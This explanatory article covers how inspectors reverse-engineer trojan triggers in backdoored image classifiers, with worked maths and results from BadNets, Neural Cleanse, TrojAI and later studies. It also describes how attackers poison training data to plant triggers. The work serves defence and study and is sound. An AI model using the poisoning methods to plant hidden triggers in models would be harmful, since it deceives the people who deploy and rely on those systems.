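# Reverse-engineering trojan triggers in image classifiers: how the search works and what priors such as diversity and topological simplicity add

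## Trojaned image classifiers and what an inspector has to work with

A trojaned (or backdoored) image classifier is a model that someone has trained or altered so that a hidden pattern, the trigger, makes it give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. The model performs about as well as an untampered one on ordinary images, so ordinary testing does not expose it. Trigger inversion is one way to look for the tampering. An inspector starts with the finished model and a few clean images, searches for a pattern that flips the model's predictions, and then tries to determine whether someone planted it. The search is hard because many patterns flip predictions, even in untampered models. Researchers therefore build priors into the search, which are assumptions about what a planted trigger looks like, such as that it is small or comes in one piece.

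### How a trigger gets into a model

An image classifier takes an image as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for the red, green and blue levels, and outputs a probability for each class. The class with the highest probability is the predicted label. The classifier computes these probabilities using its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the predictions on a large set of labelled images match the labels.

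An attacker who can tamper with a classifier's training images can make it learn an extra rule. For example, a model might sort traffic signs into five classes. The attacker chooses a target label, such as "speed limit", and a trigger, such as a small orange polygon. They paste the polygon onto a fraction of the training images, change the labels of those images to "speed limit", and train the model as usual. The trained model classifies clean signs correctly but labels any sign with the polygon "speed limit". Its architecture is the same as a clean model's, so the extra rule exists only in the weights.

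Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the attack in *BadNets* with an example very close to this one. They trained a detector on photographs of US road signs so that it would label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign if the sign had a yellow square on it, roughly the size of a Post-it note. It did so for 90.3% of stop signs with the square. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained without the trojan. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

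The attacker may need very few poisoned images. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added about 50 to a face-recognition training set of about 600,000 images, and the trigger then worked more than 90% of the time.

That last figure is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of images from other classes that a trigger sends to the target label. An attacker wants both a high ASR and normal accuracy on clean images, and can get both. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues trojaned a model that recognises 43 kinds of German traffic sign, using a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the corner of a 32-by-32 image. The ASR was 97.40%, and accuracy on clean images was 96.51%, against 96.83% for a clean version of the same model. A buyer who tested the trojaned model on clean images would see only the 96.51%, because they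 would have no clean version to compare it with.

### Which classes the attack covers, and what the trigger looks like

A trigger's source classes are the classes whose images it is meant to flip. In an all-to-one attack, every class except the target is a source class, so the orange polygon makes the classifier label stop signs, yield signs and everything else as speed limits. A one-to-one attack has a single source class, so the polygon flips stop signs to speed limits but has no effect on yield signs. In an all-to-all attack, the attacker gives every class its own wrong label.

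Much of the evidence on these variants comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2020 to develop ways to detect trojans in finished models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built thousands of clean and trojaned models for the programme and tested research teams' detectors on models the teams had not seen.

A one-to-one attack takes extra work, because a model trained with the polygon only on mislabelled images may learn that the polygon alone means "speed limit". *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes how the model builders also pasted the trigger onto images from other classes and kept the correct labels, so that the model had to learn the combination of polygon and stop sign. This makes inspection harder, because an inspector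 could try exactly the right polygon on yield signs and see no effect. The success rate also depends on which classes are tested. In a five-class model with equal numbers of each sign, a perfect one-to-one trigger scores 100% on its source class but only 25% across all four non-target classes.

Triggers differ in appearance too. The polygon and the Post-it note are patch triggers, which replace the pixels in only one region of the image. Three other kinds spread over the whole image.

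- A faint overlay mixes a second picture into the first. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, tested one that blends in a Hello Kitty image at 15% strength.
- A colour filter shifts the colours everywhere, as a sepia tone does. NIST's *image-classification-aug2020*, the second TrojAI test set, includes five Instagram-style filters alongside the polygons.
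- A warp bends the image slightly and adds no new content at all.

Warps are the hardest of these for people to notice. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) asked human testers to tell warped images from clean ones, and the testers got 28.0% wrong. With patches, overlays and two other older kinds of trigger, the error rate was between 2.6% and 7.7%. Nguyen and Tran designed the attack to evade inversion, reasoning that the defences of the day all assumed a patch. Patches are still the natural place to begin, because a search can use the assumption that the trigger is small and in one place.

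### What the inspector has and lacks

Hu, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection*, consider an ordinary user who has received a trained model. The user has its architecture and weights, so they can run it on any image and follow every step of the calculation. They also have a few clean, correctly labelled images. NIST supplied 10 to 20 per class in the second TrojAI test set, which is enough to test a candidate trigger but far too few to train a replacement model.

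The inspector does not have the training data, which includes the poisoned images that would reveal the attack. Li and colleagues explain that a company or government may have bought the model without the right to see the data, or that the model may be so old that the data is lost. The inspector has also never seen an image with the trigger and does not know the target label or the source classes.

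The inspector also doesn't know whether there is a trigger to find. Half the models in the TrojAI image tests were clean, and a search on a clean model will still return a candidate trigger. Odd behaviour is weak evidence of a trojan. Reese and colleagues note that a network may consistently get one category wrong because of a trojan or simply because of bad training. NIST therefore kept the accuracy of its test models as high as it could, which removes a source of confusion that an inspector outside the laboratory would still face.

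Trigger inversion is one of several defences against trojans. Another family checks the training data for poisoned examples, which requires access to that data. A second filters inputs once the model is in use, for instance by superimposing other images on each incoming picture and flagging those whose predicted label does not change. It can catch an attack only when the attacker uses the trigger. A third looks for statistical anomalies in the weights. Reese and colleagues found this approach fast and effective on small models, given a reference set of other models for comparison, but much weaker on large ones. They rate trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, although it requires considerably more computation.

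Besides helping the inspector judge whether a model is trojaned, a recovered trigger provides a target label and a picture of the pattern that makes the model predict it. Wang and colleagues used their recovered triggers to build a filter that rejects images containing the trigger. They also used them to repair the model by retraining it on triggered images with the correct labels, a step known as unlearning.

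It is less clear how closely the recovered trigger has to match the planted one. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) notes that once the target label is known, unlearning can bring the ASR below 30% even with randomly generated images in place of the trigger. For that kind of repair, the label may matter more than what the trigger looks like. The paper still argues for precise reconstruction, because newer attacks hide the trigger among the ordinary features of the source class, and a loose search will recover those features instead. It also reports that precision and detection accuracy rise together across six combinations of attack and dataset. This evidence is less persuasive than the argument about hidden triggers, because the accuracies all lie between 0.96 and 0.99, which leaves little room to see a correlation.

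### Gradient descent on the image

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the predictions are on a fixed set of images. An inspector searches for a trigger with the same algorithm, but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image instead.

Suppose the inspector wants to push a picture $x$ of a stop sign into some class $t$, here "speed limit". Write $f_t(x)$ for the probability that the model gives to class $t$, and $\delta$ for the change to the picture. A suitable loss is

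$$L(\delta) = -\log f_t(x+\delta).$$

The loss is about 3.9 when the model gives "speed limit" a probability of 0.02 and about 0.1 when the probability is 0.9, so lowering the loss means making the model more confident in the wrong answer.

The next step is to find out how the loss would respond to a small change in each number that makes up the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 such numbers, and a single backward pass through the network gives the slope of the loss for all of them at once. Together these slopes are the gradient, $\nabla_\delta L$. The inspector moves every number a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss,

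$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - \eta\,\nabla_\delta L(\delta),$$

where $\eta$ sets the length of the step, then trims any value that has left the valid colour range, and repeats. This procedure is gradient descent. It requires the weights, because the slopes depend on them, but none of the training data. It also suits images particularly well. As Reese and colleagues point out, an image model is differentiable all the way back to its input, whereas a language model takes in separate tokens that cannot change by a small amount.

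A trigger has to work on more than one picture, so the inspector uses the same $\delta$ on all $n$ clean images and minimises the average loss:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log f_t(x_i+\delta).$$

This formula does not favour an orange polygon over any other change that lowers the loss. Depending on where it starts, gradient descent may produce tiny changes across the whole picture. Practical methods therefore restrict the change, usually by splitting it into a mask and a pattern.

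### Adversarial perturbations

The same procedure works on models that nobody has tampered with, where it produces an adversarial perturbation. This is a change to an image, often too slight to see, that makes the model misclassify it. Gu and colleagues describe such perturbations as bugs in benign models, unlike backdoors, which someone has inserted.

Wang and colleagues write that a trigger works on arbitrary images, while an adversarial perturbation fits one image and fails on others. This distinction holds for ordinary perturbations but not for universal ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) had already shown in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that a single, barely visible change can make a state-of-the-art classifier misclassify most natural images. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), universal perturbations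 with norms no larger than 4% of the image's norm fooled classifiers about 80% of the time.

An attacker can aim a universal perturbation at a chosen label, but even an untargeted one generally pushes most images towards one common class, as *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) notes. An untampered model can therefore have a pattern that sends most images to a single wrong label, as an all-to-one trigger does. Li and colleagues call universal perturbations a kind of "natural" backdoor, and patterns that flip an untampered model's predictions are also called natural triggers.

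A planted trigger differs from these patterns in its history, which the inspector cannot see, though there may be indirect signs. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) assumes that a planted trigger keeps working after small disturbances, since an attacker who means to use it in realistic conditions must expect compression and resizing. The assumption is reasonable for a sticker on a road sign, but less safe when the attacker can feed digital files straight into the model and doesn't need a robust trigger.

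Reese and colleagues write that a patch that causes strong misclassification could be a trojan or an adversarial example, so a compact shape is not proof of a trojan either. Other researchers have deliberately used adversarial perturbations as triggers. The TrojAI evaluators tried to make the two easier to tell apart by training their models to resist adversarial examples, but false alarms remained a major problem throughout the programme, and the competing teams had to write filters to remove them.

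Trigger inversion therefore depends on the hypothesis that the patterns a search recovers from trojaned models will generally look different from those it recovers from clean ones. Hu and colleagues describe this hypothesis as common to methods of this type. If the search keeps finding adversarial perturbations in both kinds of model, there will be little difference to detect.

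## Setting up the search: mask, pattern and loss

Most trigger searches on image classifiers follow the form that Wang and colleagues introduced with Neural Cleanse in 2019, and Hu and colleagues built their method on it. The inspector assumes that one label is the target and looks for the smallest patch that makes the model classify clean images from the other classes as that label. They then repeat the search for every other label.

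### The mask and the pattern

The search has two unknowns. The mask $m$ sets which pixels the trigger replaces, and the pattern $\theta$ supplies the new colours. Together they turn a clean image $x$ into an altered one:

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\theta.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask has one value per pixel, which applies equally to red, green and blue, while the pattern has three. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the search therefore optimizes 50,176 mask values and 150,528 pattern values.

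An attacker who pastes a sticker onto an image uses a mask of only 0s and 1s. Gradient descent cannot search over such masks because it changes each value in small steps, and these masks allow no values between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues therefore let each mask value be anything from 0 to 1, where intermediate values blend the image's original colour with the pattern's.

Take one pixel of a stop sign, with red, green and blue levels of (200, 30, 40), and suppose the pattern has orange, (255, 140, 0), at that spot. If $m=0$ the pixel stays red, and if $m=1$ it turns orange. If $m=0.25$ it becomes

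$$0.75\times(200, 30, 40) + 0.25\times(255, 140, 0) = (213.75,\ 57.5,\ 30),$$

which is a red shifted slightly towards orange.

The backward pass then gives the slope of the loss for each of these three levels. Suppose the slopes are −0.0001, −0.0002 and +0.0001. Raising the mask value moves the pixel towards orange, and the full distance from the original red to orange is (55, 110, −40). The slope for the mask value is therefore

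$$(-0.0001)(55) + (-0.0002)(110) + (0.0001)(-40) = -0.0315.$$

The slope for the mask is negative, so more orange lowers the loss, and gradient descent raises the mask value here. The slopes for the pattern are the three original slopes multiplied by 0.25, because only a quarter of any change in the pattern's colour reaches the image.

### The loss and its weight

With $n$ clean images and an assumed target label $t$, Neural Cleanse solves

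$$\min_{m,\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log f_t\big((1-m)\odot x_i + m\odot\theta\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1.$$

The first term is the same average classification loss as before, with the mask and pattern in place of $\delta$. The second term penalizes the mask's size, measured by the L1 norm $\lVert m\rVert_1$. This is the sum of the mask's values, so a solid 4-by-4 square has a norm of 16. Without the penalty, the mask could cover the whole stop sign and the pattern could become a picture of a speed-limit sign, which would flip every image's label without showing whether the classifier has a trojan. The penalty depends only on the sum of the mask's values, so a scattered mask gets the same penalty as a compact one with the same sum.

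The weight $\lambda$ acts as a penalty per pixel. In the example above, setting $\lambda$ to 0.01 changes the slope for the mask value from −0.0315 to −0.0215, so the mask still grows at that pixel. Setting it to 0.05 makes the slope positive, so the mask shrinks there. The search returns a large smear if $\lambda$ is too low, while too high a value shrinks the mask to nothing and no images flip.

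The right penalty weight $\lambda$ differs between models and between labels, so Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search to keep more than 99% of the images flipping. Their published code (Wang, 2018, *visualizer.py*) starts with $\lambda$ at zero so the search can first find a pattern of any size that works. The penalty switches on after ten steps in a row at 99% or better. The default settings then multiply $\lambda$ by 1.5 after every ten such steps in a row, and divide it by about 1.8 after ten in a row below 99%. The mask shrinks until too few images flip, grows a little, and shrinks again. The code returns the smallest mask that reached 99%.

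### Repeating the search for every label

The inspector runs the search once per label, so a classifier of 43 traffic signs requires 43 searches. A label is suspect if its recovered trigger is much smaller than the others'. For a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, Wang and colleagues' search took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours on one graphics card, and they estimated that a full analysis of their largest models would take up to 17 days. They cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by stopping every search early and finishing only those for the 100 most promising labels and another 100 chosen at random for comparison.

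One-to-one attacks, in which the trigger works on only one source class, require more searches. The inspector has to search every pair of source and target classes, which means 1,806 searches for 43 signs.

Wang and colleagues compared the recovered triggers with the planted ones in six trojaned models. An attacker had poisoned the training data of four models, and for the other two had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons and then retrained part of the network.

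| Model | Planted trigger (L1 norm) | Recovered trigger (L1 norm) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces, neuron attack with a square | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces, neuron attack with a watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 |

All six recovered triggers flipped the classification of more than 97.5% of images. In the first four models, they appeared in the same place as the planted trigger, though some pixels were missing and some colours were wrong. In the last two, they appeared elsewhere and looked different. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the mismatch. The model may not have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour, and the size penalty removes any pixel the attack doesn't need. A successful search returns a small pattern that exploits the backdoor, which may be a fragment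 of the planted trigger or a different pattern.

### Searching on many images or on one

Averaging the loss over many images favours a pattern that works on all of them. A change that pushes one stop sign over the decision boundary but does little for the other images lowers the average only slightly. Wang and colleagues had many images because they ran the search on the model's training set. An inspector would not normally have that set, but they report that test images worked about as well.

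Hu and colleagues instead define the loss on a single image and recover three candidate triggers from each image. Each step takes less compute because the model processes one image rather than a hundred. Using a single image also suits one-to-one attacks, where the trigger works on only one source class. A search that must flip 99% of images from all the non-target classes cannot return such a trigger, but a search on one stop sign can if stop signs are the source class.

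The drawback of using a single image is that nothing in the search favors a general pattern over one that exploits the details of that image. Hu and colleagues note that their search can return two kinds of false trigger, adversarial noise and changes to the object itself, such as painting over the part of the sign that identifies it. They use a separate classifier, the trojan-detection network, to distinguish these from real triggers.

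Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, measured how well such patterns work on other images. They gave each method one clean image and the correct target label, tested the recovered pattern on other images, and averaged the results over ten starting images. On a TrojAI model with a polygon trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) was 12.2% for Neural Cleanse's patterns, 28.4% for those of Hu and colleagues, and 100% for the planted trigger. On a model with a nine-pixel trigger, the ASR was zero for both methods.

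The lack of images cannot fully explain the result, because plain gradient descent on a single image, with no mask and a cap on the size of the change, reached 36% and 84% on the same two models. The test is also stricter than Hu and colleagues' own use of the method, in which a candidate trigger is one of several pieces of evidence and need not work on other images.

Sun and Kolter's method, SmoothInv, can recover a trigger from a single image. It runs the model on 40 copies of the image with random noise added, averages the outputs, and follows the gradient of that average. The noise tends to disrupt delicate adversarial changes, whereas a planted trigger usually survives it. The resulting patterns had an ASR of 88% on the TrojAI model and 99.5% on the nine-pixel one. These figures may overstate how well the method works, since Sun and Kolter kept the best of eight settings for each starting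 image.

They also found that patterns aimed at the true target label worked on other images, while patterns aimed at ordinary labels barely did. An inspector can therefore save computation by searching for patterns on one image and then testing them on the rest.

### Additive perturbations and generator networks

A mask suits a patch, because a patch covers the pixels beneath it. A faint overlay changes every pixel slightly and covers nothing, so adding a perturbation to the image is more natural. In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) search for a perturbation $v$ that turns an image $x$ into $x+v$, with any out-of-range values trimmed. Their method, PT-RED, takes one source class and one target label at a time. It starts from $v=0$ and follows the gradient until 80% of the source-class images flip to the target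 label.

PT-RED has no size penalty, so there is no $\lambda$ to tune. The perturbation starts at zero and tends to grow with each step, so its final size is a rough measure of how hard it was to flip images from one class to the other. A pair of classes that an attacker has trojaned should need a much smaller perturbation than other pairs.

Xiang and colleagues compared PT-RED with Neural Cleanse on four groups of 25 small image classifiers with ten classes. One trigger altered four pixels, and the other was a chessboard pattern too faint to see. The table gives the share of models that each method judged correctly.

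| Models | PT-RED | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Four pixels, one source class | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| Faint chessboard, one source class | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Faint chessboard, nine source classes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clean | 1.00 | 0.84 |

The two chessboard rows suggest that Neural Cleanse's main handicap was its assumption that the trigger works on every class, rather than its use of masking instead of adding. It caught every model with the faint overlay when all nine other classes were source classes, but missed most of them when there was only one source class. The mask formula can imitate a faint overlay quite well by giving every pixel a mask value close to zero.

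Xiang and colleagues may also have run Neural Cleanse with a far heavier size penalty than the original method used. They say $\lambda$ defaults to 1.5 in the published code, but in Wang's code 1.5 is the factor by which $\lambda$ rises during the search.

A different approach is to train a network that produces triggers on demand. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *DeepInspect*, train a generator $G(z,t)$, which takes random numbers $z$ and a target label $t$ and outputs a perturbation to add to the image. The training loss has three parts:

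- a classification loss for label $t$, as in Neural Cleanse;
- a term that keeps the altered image hard to tell from the original;
- a penalty on the perturbation's L1 norm, which applies only above a threshold that the inspector chooses.

Once trained, the generator can produce many candidates for any label, one for each draw of $z$. But none of the three terms rewards variety, so the candidates for a label may be nearly identical.

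DeepInspect does not need clean images either. It first reconstructs substitutes by searching for inputs that the model assigns to each class with high confidence. Training its generator takes a lot of computation, so the generator saves time only when it replaces hundreds of separate searches. Neural Cleanse was 1.7 times faster than DeepInspect on a model with 10 classes and 1.2 times faster with 43, but DeepInspect was 5.3 times faster with 1,000 classes and 9.7 times faster with 2,622.

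### Why the mask and pattern are hard to optimise together

In the worked pixel above, the pattern's slopes were multiplied by the mask value, and the mask's slope depended on the pattern's colour. The mask and pattern therefore each affect how well the search can improve the other. Suppose a pixel would help the attack if it were orange, but the pattern starts out blue there. Blue does not help, so the size penalty pushes the mask value towards zero. With the mask near zero, hardly any gradient reaches the pattern, so the colour stops improving and the pixel drops out of the trigger, even though the right colour would have helped the attack enough to outweigh the penalty.

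The search can then get stuck in a local optimum, a solution that no small step improves even though a much better one exists elsewhere. Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, plotted Neural Cleanse's loss around the best solution and found several separate dips where this could happen.

Tao and colleagues also looked at the masks from ten runs with random starting points, each searching an untampered model for a natural trigger that makes it classify planes as dogs. Many mask values lay between 0 and 0.1, so the trigger faintly tinted many pixels and replaced few outright. One such trigger changed 725 of the image's 1,024 pixels and had an ASR of 66%. The faint pixels mattered, because the ASR fell quickly once the researchers had removed all but about 150 pixels.

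Their remedy is to do without the mask. Each colour value in the image gets two unknowns, $b^{+}$ for brightening and $b^{-}$ for darkening:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}\big(x + 255\,s(b^{+}) - 255\,s(b^{-})\big), \qquad s(b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh b + 1).$$

Here "clip" trims the result to the valid colour range. The function $s$ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends. At $b^{+}=-3$ the formula adds 0.6 to the colour value, at 0 it adds 127.5, and at 3 it adds 254.4. A penalty on the total change replaces the penalty on the mask and pushes most of the unknowns to the low end of the curve, where the colour barely changes.

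The formula needs two curves because a single curve from full darkening to full brightening would be steepest at "no change", where the search is unlikely to settle. With two curves, both are flat around "no change". The formula also doesn't multiply one unknown by another, so a pixel that drops out does not lose its colour information in the same way.

Tao and colleagues tested this on eight pairs of ImageNet classes, again looking for natural triggers in an untampered model. Neural Cleanse's triggers had an average ASR of 42% on new images and altered more than 25,000 pixels, about half the picture. The new triggers had an ASR of 62% and altered between 432 and 822 pixels. The new search was 2.15 times faster, taking just over four minutes per trigger.

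These are large gains in optimisation, but a better search also finds smaller triggers in clean models, so detection improves only if the gap between clean and trojaned models widens. When Tao and colleagues used their search in K-Arm, an existing trojan scanner, its accuracy on 300 TrojAI models rose by 2% from close to 90%. The benefit was clearer on four published models trojaned with the WaNet warping attack. The new search detected all four, which Neural Cleanse had missed.

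The reformulated search still needs several images. In Sun and Kolter's single-image test, its patterns had an attack success rate of only 10.8% on the TrojAI model, slightly lower than Neural Cleanse's.

### Recognising a failed run

A search always returns something, so the inspector has to judge whether it worked. The most obvious warning is a mask that stays large, but a large mask is also the correct result for a label that nobody has attacked. Tao and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to look for a trigger that makes a classifier label sea turtles as kangaroos. The mask it returned covered 27,000 of about 50,000 pixels, and the trigger flipped only 28% of new images. Neural Cleanse had missed a trigger of 822 pixels with an attack success rate of 70%.

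A success rate that stalls below its target is another warning sign. If no mask reaches 99%, Wang's code returns the last one it tried, in the same format as a successful mask. An inspector who looks only at mask sizes could mistake a small mask that flips few images for a small trigger. Xiang and colleagues had the opposite problem with Neural Cleanse. For some labels, the search never reached even 80% and stopped only when the mask hit a size limit. They excluded those labels because the inflated sizes would have distorted the comparison with the rest.

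The success rate on the images used in the search can also be misleading. In Tao and colleagues' ImageNet test, the target was 90% success on 50 images, but Neural Cleanse's triggers averaged 42% on new ones. It is safer to hold back some clean images, round the mask to 0s and 1s, and measure the ASR again. If it drops sharply after rounding, the trigger depended on faint tints spread over many pixels rather than on an opaque patch like a sticker.

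The inspector can also repeat the search from a different random start. If one run ends with a mask of 40 pixels and another with 700 at the same success rate, the second got stuck at a worse solution. Differences in position are less informative because the TrojAI model builders placed triggers at random locations during training. The same polygon may work anywhere on the sign, so two good runs can put it in different corners. A model may also contain more than one trigger. When Wang and colleagues planted nine identical squares in different places, all with the same target label, a single run recovered only one of them.

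## Estimating the size of the search and how many triggers would work

How hard a trigger is to find depends on how many candidates there are and how many of them would flip the model's predictions. There are far too many candidates to search by trial and error unless the inspector assumes something about what the trigger looks like. A trojaned model usually responds to many patterns besides the planted trigger, which makes it easier to find one that works but harder to tell which one the attacker used.

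### Counting the candidates

A trigger either replaces a pixel or leaves it unchanged. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so there are $2^{50{,}176}$ possible masks, or about $10^{15{,}104}$, not counting colour choices.

Suppose the inspector assumes the trigger is a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. The patch fits into the image in $220\times220=48{,}400$ positions. Each of its 25 pixels has three 8-bit colour values, so there are $2^{600}$ ways to colour the patch, about $4\times10^{180}$. If the patch must be one flat colour, only $2^{24}$ colourings remain, about 17 million.

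The target label is also unknown. A classifier with 25 classes has 25 possible targets, or $25\times24=600$ source-target pairs if the trigger may work on only one source class. In the second TrojAI test set, NIST included triggers that attack one, two or all classes. Triggers with two source classes don't increase the number of pairs to search, because a search would find such a trigger under either of its two pairs.

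| What the inspector assumes | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Any set of pixels, ignoring colour | about $10^{15{,}104}$ |
| A 5-by-5 patch, any colours | about $2\times10^{185}$ |
| A 5-by-5 patch, one flat colour | about $8\times10^{11}$ |
| The same, for each of 25 target labels | about $2\times10^{13}$ |
| The same, for each of 600 source-target pairs | about $5\times10^{14}$ |

The last two rows apply to a search that fixes the label in advance, as Neural Cleanse does. An inspector who pastes a patch onto images from every class and reads the predictions tests all 600 pairs at once.

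A computer that tests a million candidates per second could test every flat patch in a little over nine days. Testing every freely coloured patch would take it about $10^{179}$ seconds, and a machine a billion times faster would still need about $10^{170}$. Assuming a flat colour shrinks the search by a factor of about $10^{173}$, which no improvement in hardware could match.

Real triggers vary more than this example allows. In the first TrojAI test set, NIST's *image classification jun2020*, each trigger is a single-colour polygon with 3 to 12 sides, at an unknown place on the sign. If each of 12 corners could be at any pixel, there would be at most $50{,}176^{12}\times2^{24}$, or about $4\times10^{63}$, such polygons. That is a tiny fraction of the number of possible masks, but still far too many to try one by one.

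Gradient descent relies on similar patches having similar effects instead of trying every candidate trigger, so its running time does not rise in proportion to the number of candidates. Hu and colleagues found that limiting the number of connected components cut their search from about 50 iterations to about 30, which they attribute to a smaller search space. This saving is useful but tiny compared with the number of masks the limit rules out. A prior may affect which trigger a gradient search finds more than how quickly it finds one.

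### Many patterns set off the same backdoor

Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, planted a 3-by-3 trigger in a model trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They ran a trigger search repeatedly from random starting points. The recovered triggers differed widely and formed a continuous region in the space of 3-by-3 patterns. Many had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than the planted trigger. The model had generalised from the one trigger pattern in its training data to a range of patterns.

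To study this systematically, they used triggers simple enough to test every case. A 3-by-3 square in black and white has $2^9=512$ colourings, and 51 remain if rotations, reflections and colour inversions count as the same pattern. They trained a trojaned model for each of the 51, then trained generator networks to produce working triggers that were as varied as possible. The generated triggers had an average ASR above 94.3% for the true target label and below 5.8% for every other label. This suggests that so many triggers worked because of the backdoor and not because of a general weakness in the models. For a checkerboard trigger, the working patterns included the checkerboard, its inverse and some patterns between the two.

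The same thing happens with larger images. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, put a denoiser in front of each trojaned model and averaged its output over noisy copies of an image. When an image is changed to fool this smoothed model, the changes show up as visible blotches of colour. A person then picks a suspicious blotch and either crops it to use as a patch or makes a flat patch in its colour. On a five-class model with a multicoloured planted trigger, the best of these patches had an ASR of 89.2%, compared with 72.6% for the planted trigger. On TrojAI models with polygon triggers, the patches' average ASR ranged from 98.8% in the trial round to 82.2% in round three.

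Some of the flat patches worked well even though the planted trigger had many colours. A prior can therefore exclude the planted trigger and still leave other working triggers for the search to find.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether their procedure breaks clean classifiers. In a user study on the simplest TrojAI models, five participants with no background in backdoor attacks made patches with the tool. The patches had an ASR of 97% on trojaned models and 6% on clean ones.

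### The 2026 study of alternative triggers

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, from March 2026, looks at a wider range of attacks and asks what is left after a repair. The researchers trojaned two types of network, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, on three image datasets with 10, 100 and 200 classes. They used four attacks:

- BadNets, with a white square of 3 by 3 pixels;
- Blend, with a faint Hello Kitty overlay;
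- WaNet, which warps the image;
- Input-Aware, which generates a different trigger for each image.

Their explanation for alternative triggers starts with the network's features, the 512 numbers it computes from an image just before the final layer. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, so many different changes to the image can produce the same change in the features. If the planted trigger works by shifting the features in a certain direction, other patterns that cause the same shift should work too.

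The researchers estimated this direction, $d$, by averaging the features $\varphi(x)$ over clean images, averaging them again over the same images with the planted trigger, and taking the difference, scaled to length 1. They then adjusted an image $x'$ step by step to increase

$$J(x') = \log f_t(x') + \beta\,\langle \varphi(x'), d\rangle.$$

The first term rewards the target label $t$. The second, weighted by $\beta$, rewards features that lie further along the backdoor direction. In the main test, each colour value could change by at most 32 on a scale from 0 to 255.

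The resulting patterns had a higher ASR than the planted trigger in 19 of the 24 combinations of dataset, network and attack. Their ASR was above 89% in 21 of the 24, and the lowest was 63.4%, for the Input-Aware attack on the dataset with 200 classes.

The researchers then repaired the trojaned models and searched again. One repair method, BAN, retrains the model while disturbing its neurons to cause errors. Another, NAD, retrains it to imitate the internal attention maps of a clean network. The table gives the ASR after each repair for ResNet-18 with ten classes, where chance is about 10%.

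| Attack | Planted trigger after BAN | Alternatives after BAN | Planted trigger after NAD | Alternatives after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blend | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Input-Aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Unlearning gave similar results. It reduced the planted trigger's ASR to near chance for every attack except Input-Aware, but alternative triggers often still worked. Unlearning the alternatives was even less effective. In the ten-class ResNet-18 with a BadNets trojan, the alternatives still had an ASR of 97.7% after the model had trained on them with the correct labels.

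It is unclear how much of the success after repair is due to the backdoor, since some of it may reflect ordinary adversarial weakness. The researchers did not report running the same search on clean models, where adversarial perturbations can also push images into a chosen class. On the ten-class BadNets model, a plain targeted search with no backdoor term did just as well, with an ASR of 99.9% against 99.8%. The alternative triggers do move the features further along the backdoor direction, but the search optimizes for this. The patterns also differ from image to image, so they do not show that one new sticker would work on every sign. Qiao et al. and Sun et al. provide better evidence on that point, at least for patches.

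The study also tested searches that push an image away from its correct label without specifying a new one. The backdoor's target label was among the least common results. For WaNet on the ten-class ResNet-18, only 1.03% of images ended up with that label, because such a search crosses the nearest decision boundary, which is rarely the backdoor's. An inspector who doesn't specify target labels, to save computation, may therefore miss the backdoor.

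### Finding a working trigger and finding the planted one

These results separate two goals that are easy to confuse. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, call the easier one functional recovery. If $g(z)$ is the ASR of a candidate trigger $z$, functional recovery succeeds when

$$g(z) \ge \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold such as 0.9. The candidate does not have to look anything like the planted trigger.

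A working trigger is enough to reveal the target label, and to detect a trojan if the inspector can rule out the natural triggers that clean models sometimes have. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* argues that alternative triggers make detection easier, since an inspector can look for any pattern that activates the backdoor. But the study's method for confirming that a pattern uses the backdoor requires the planted trigger, which an inspector doesn't have.

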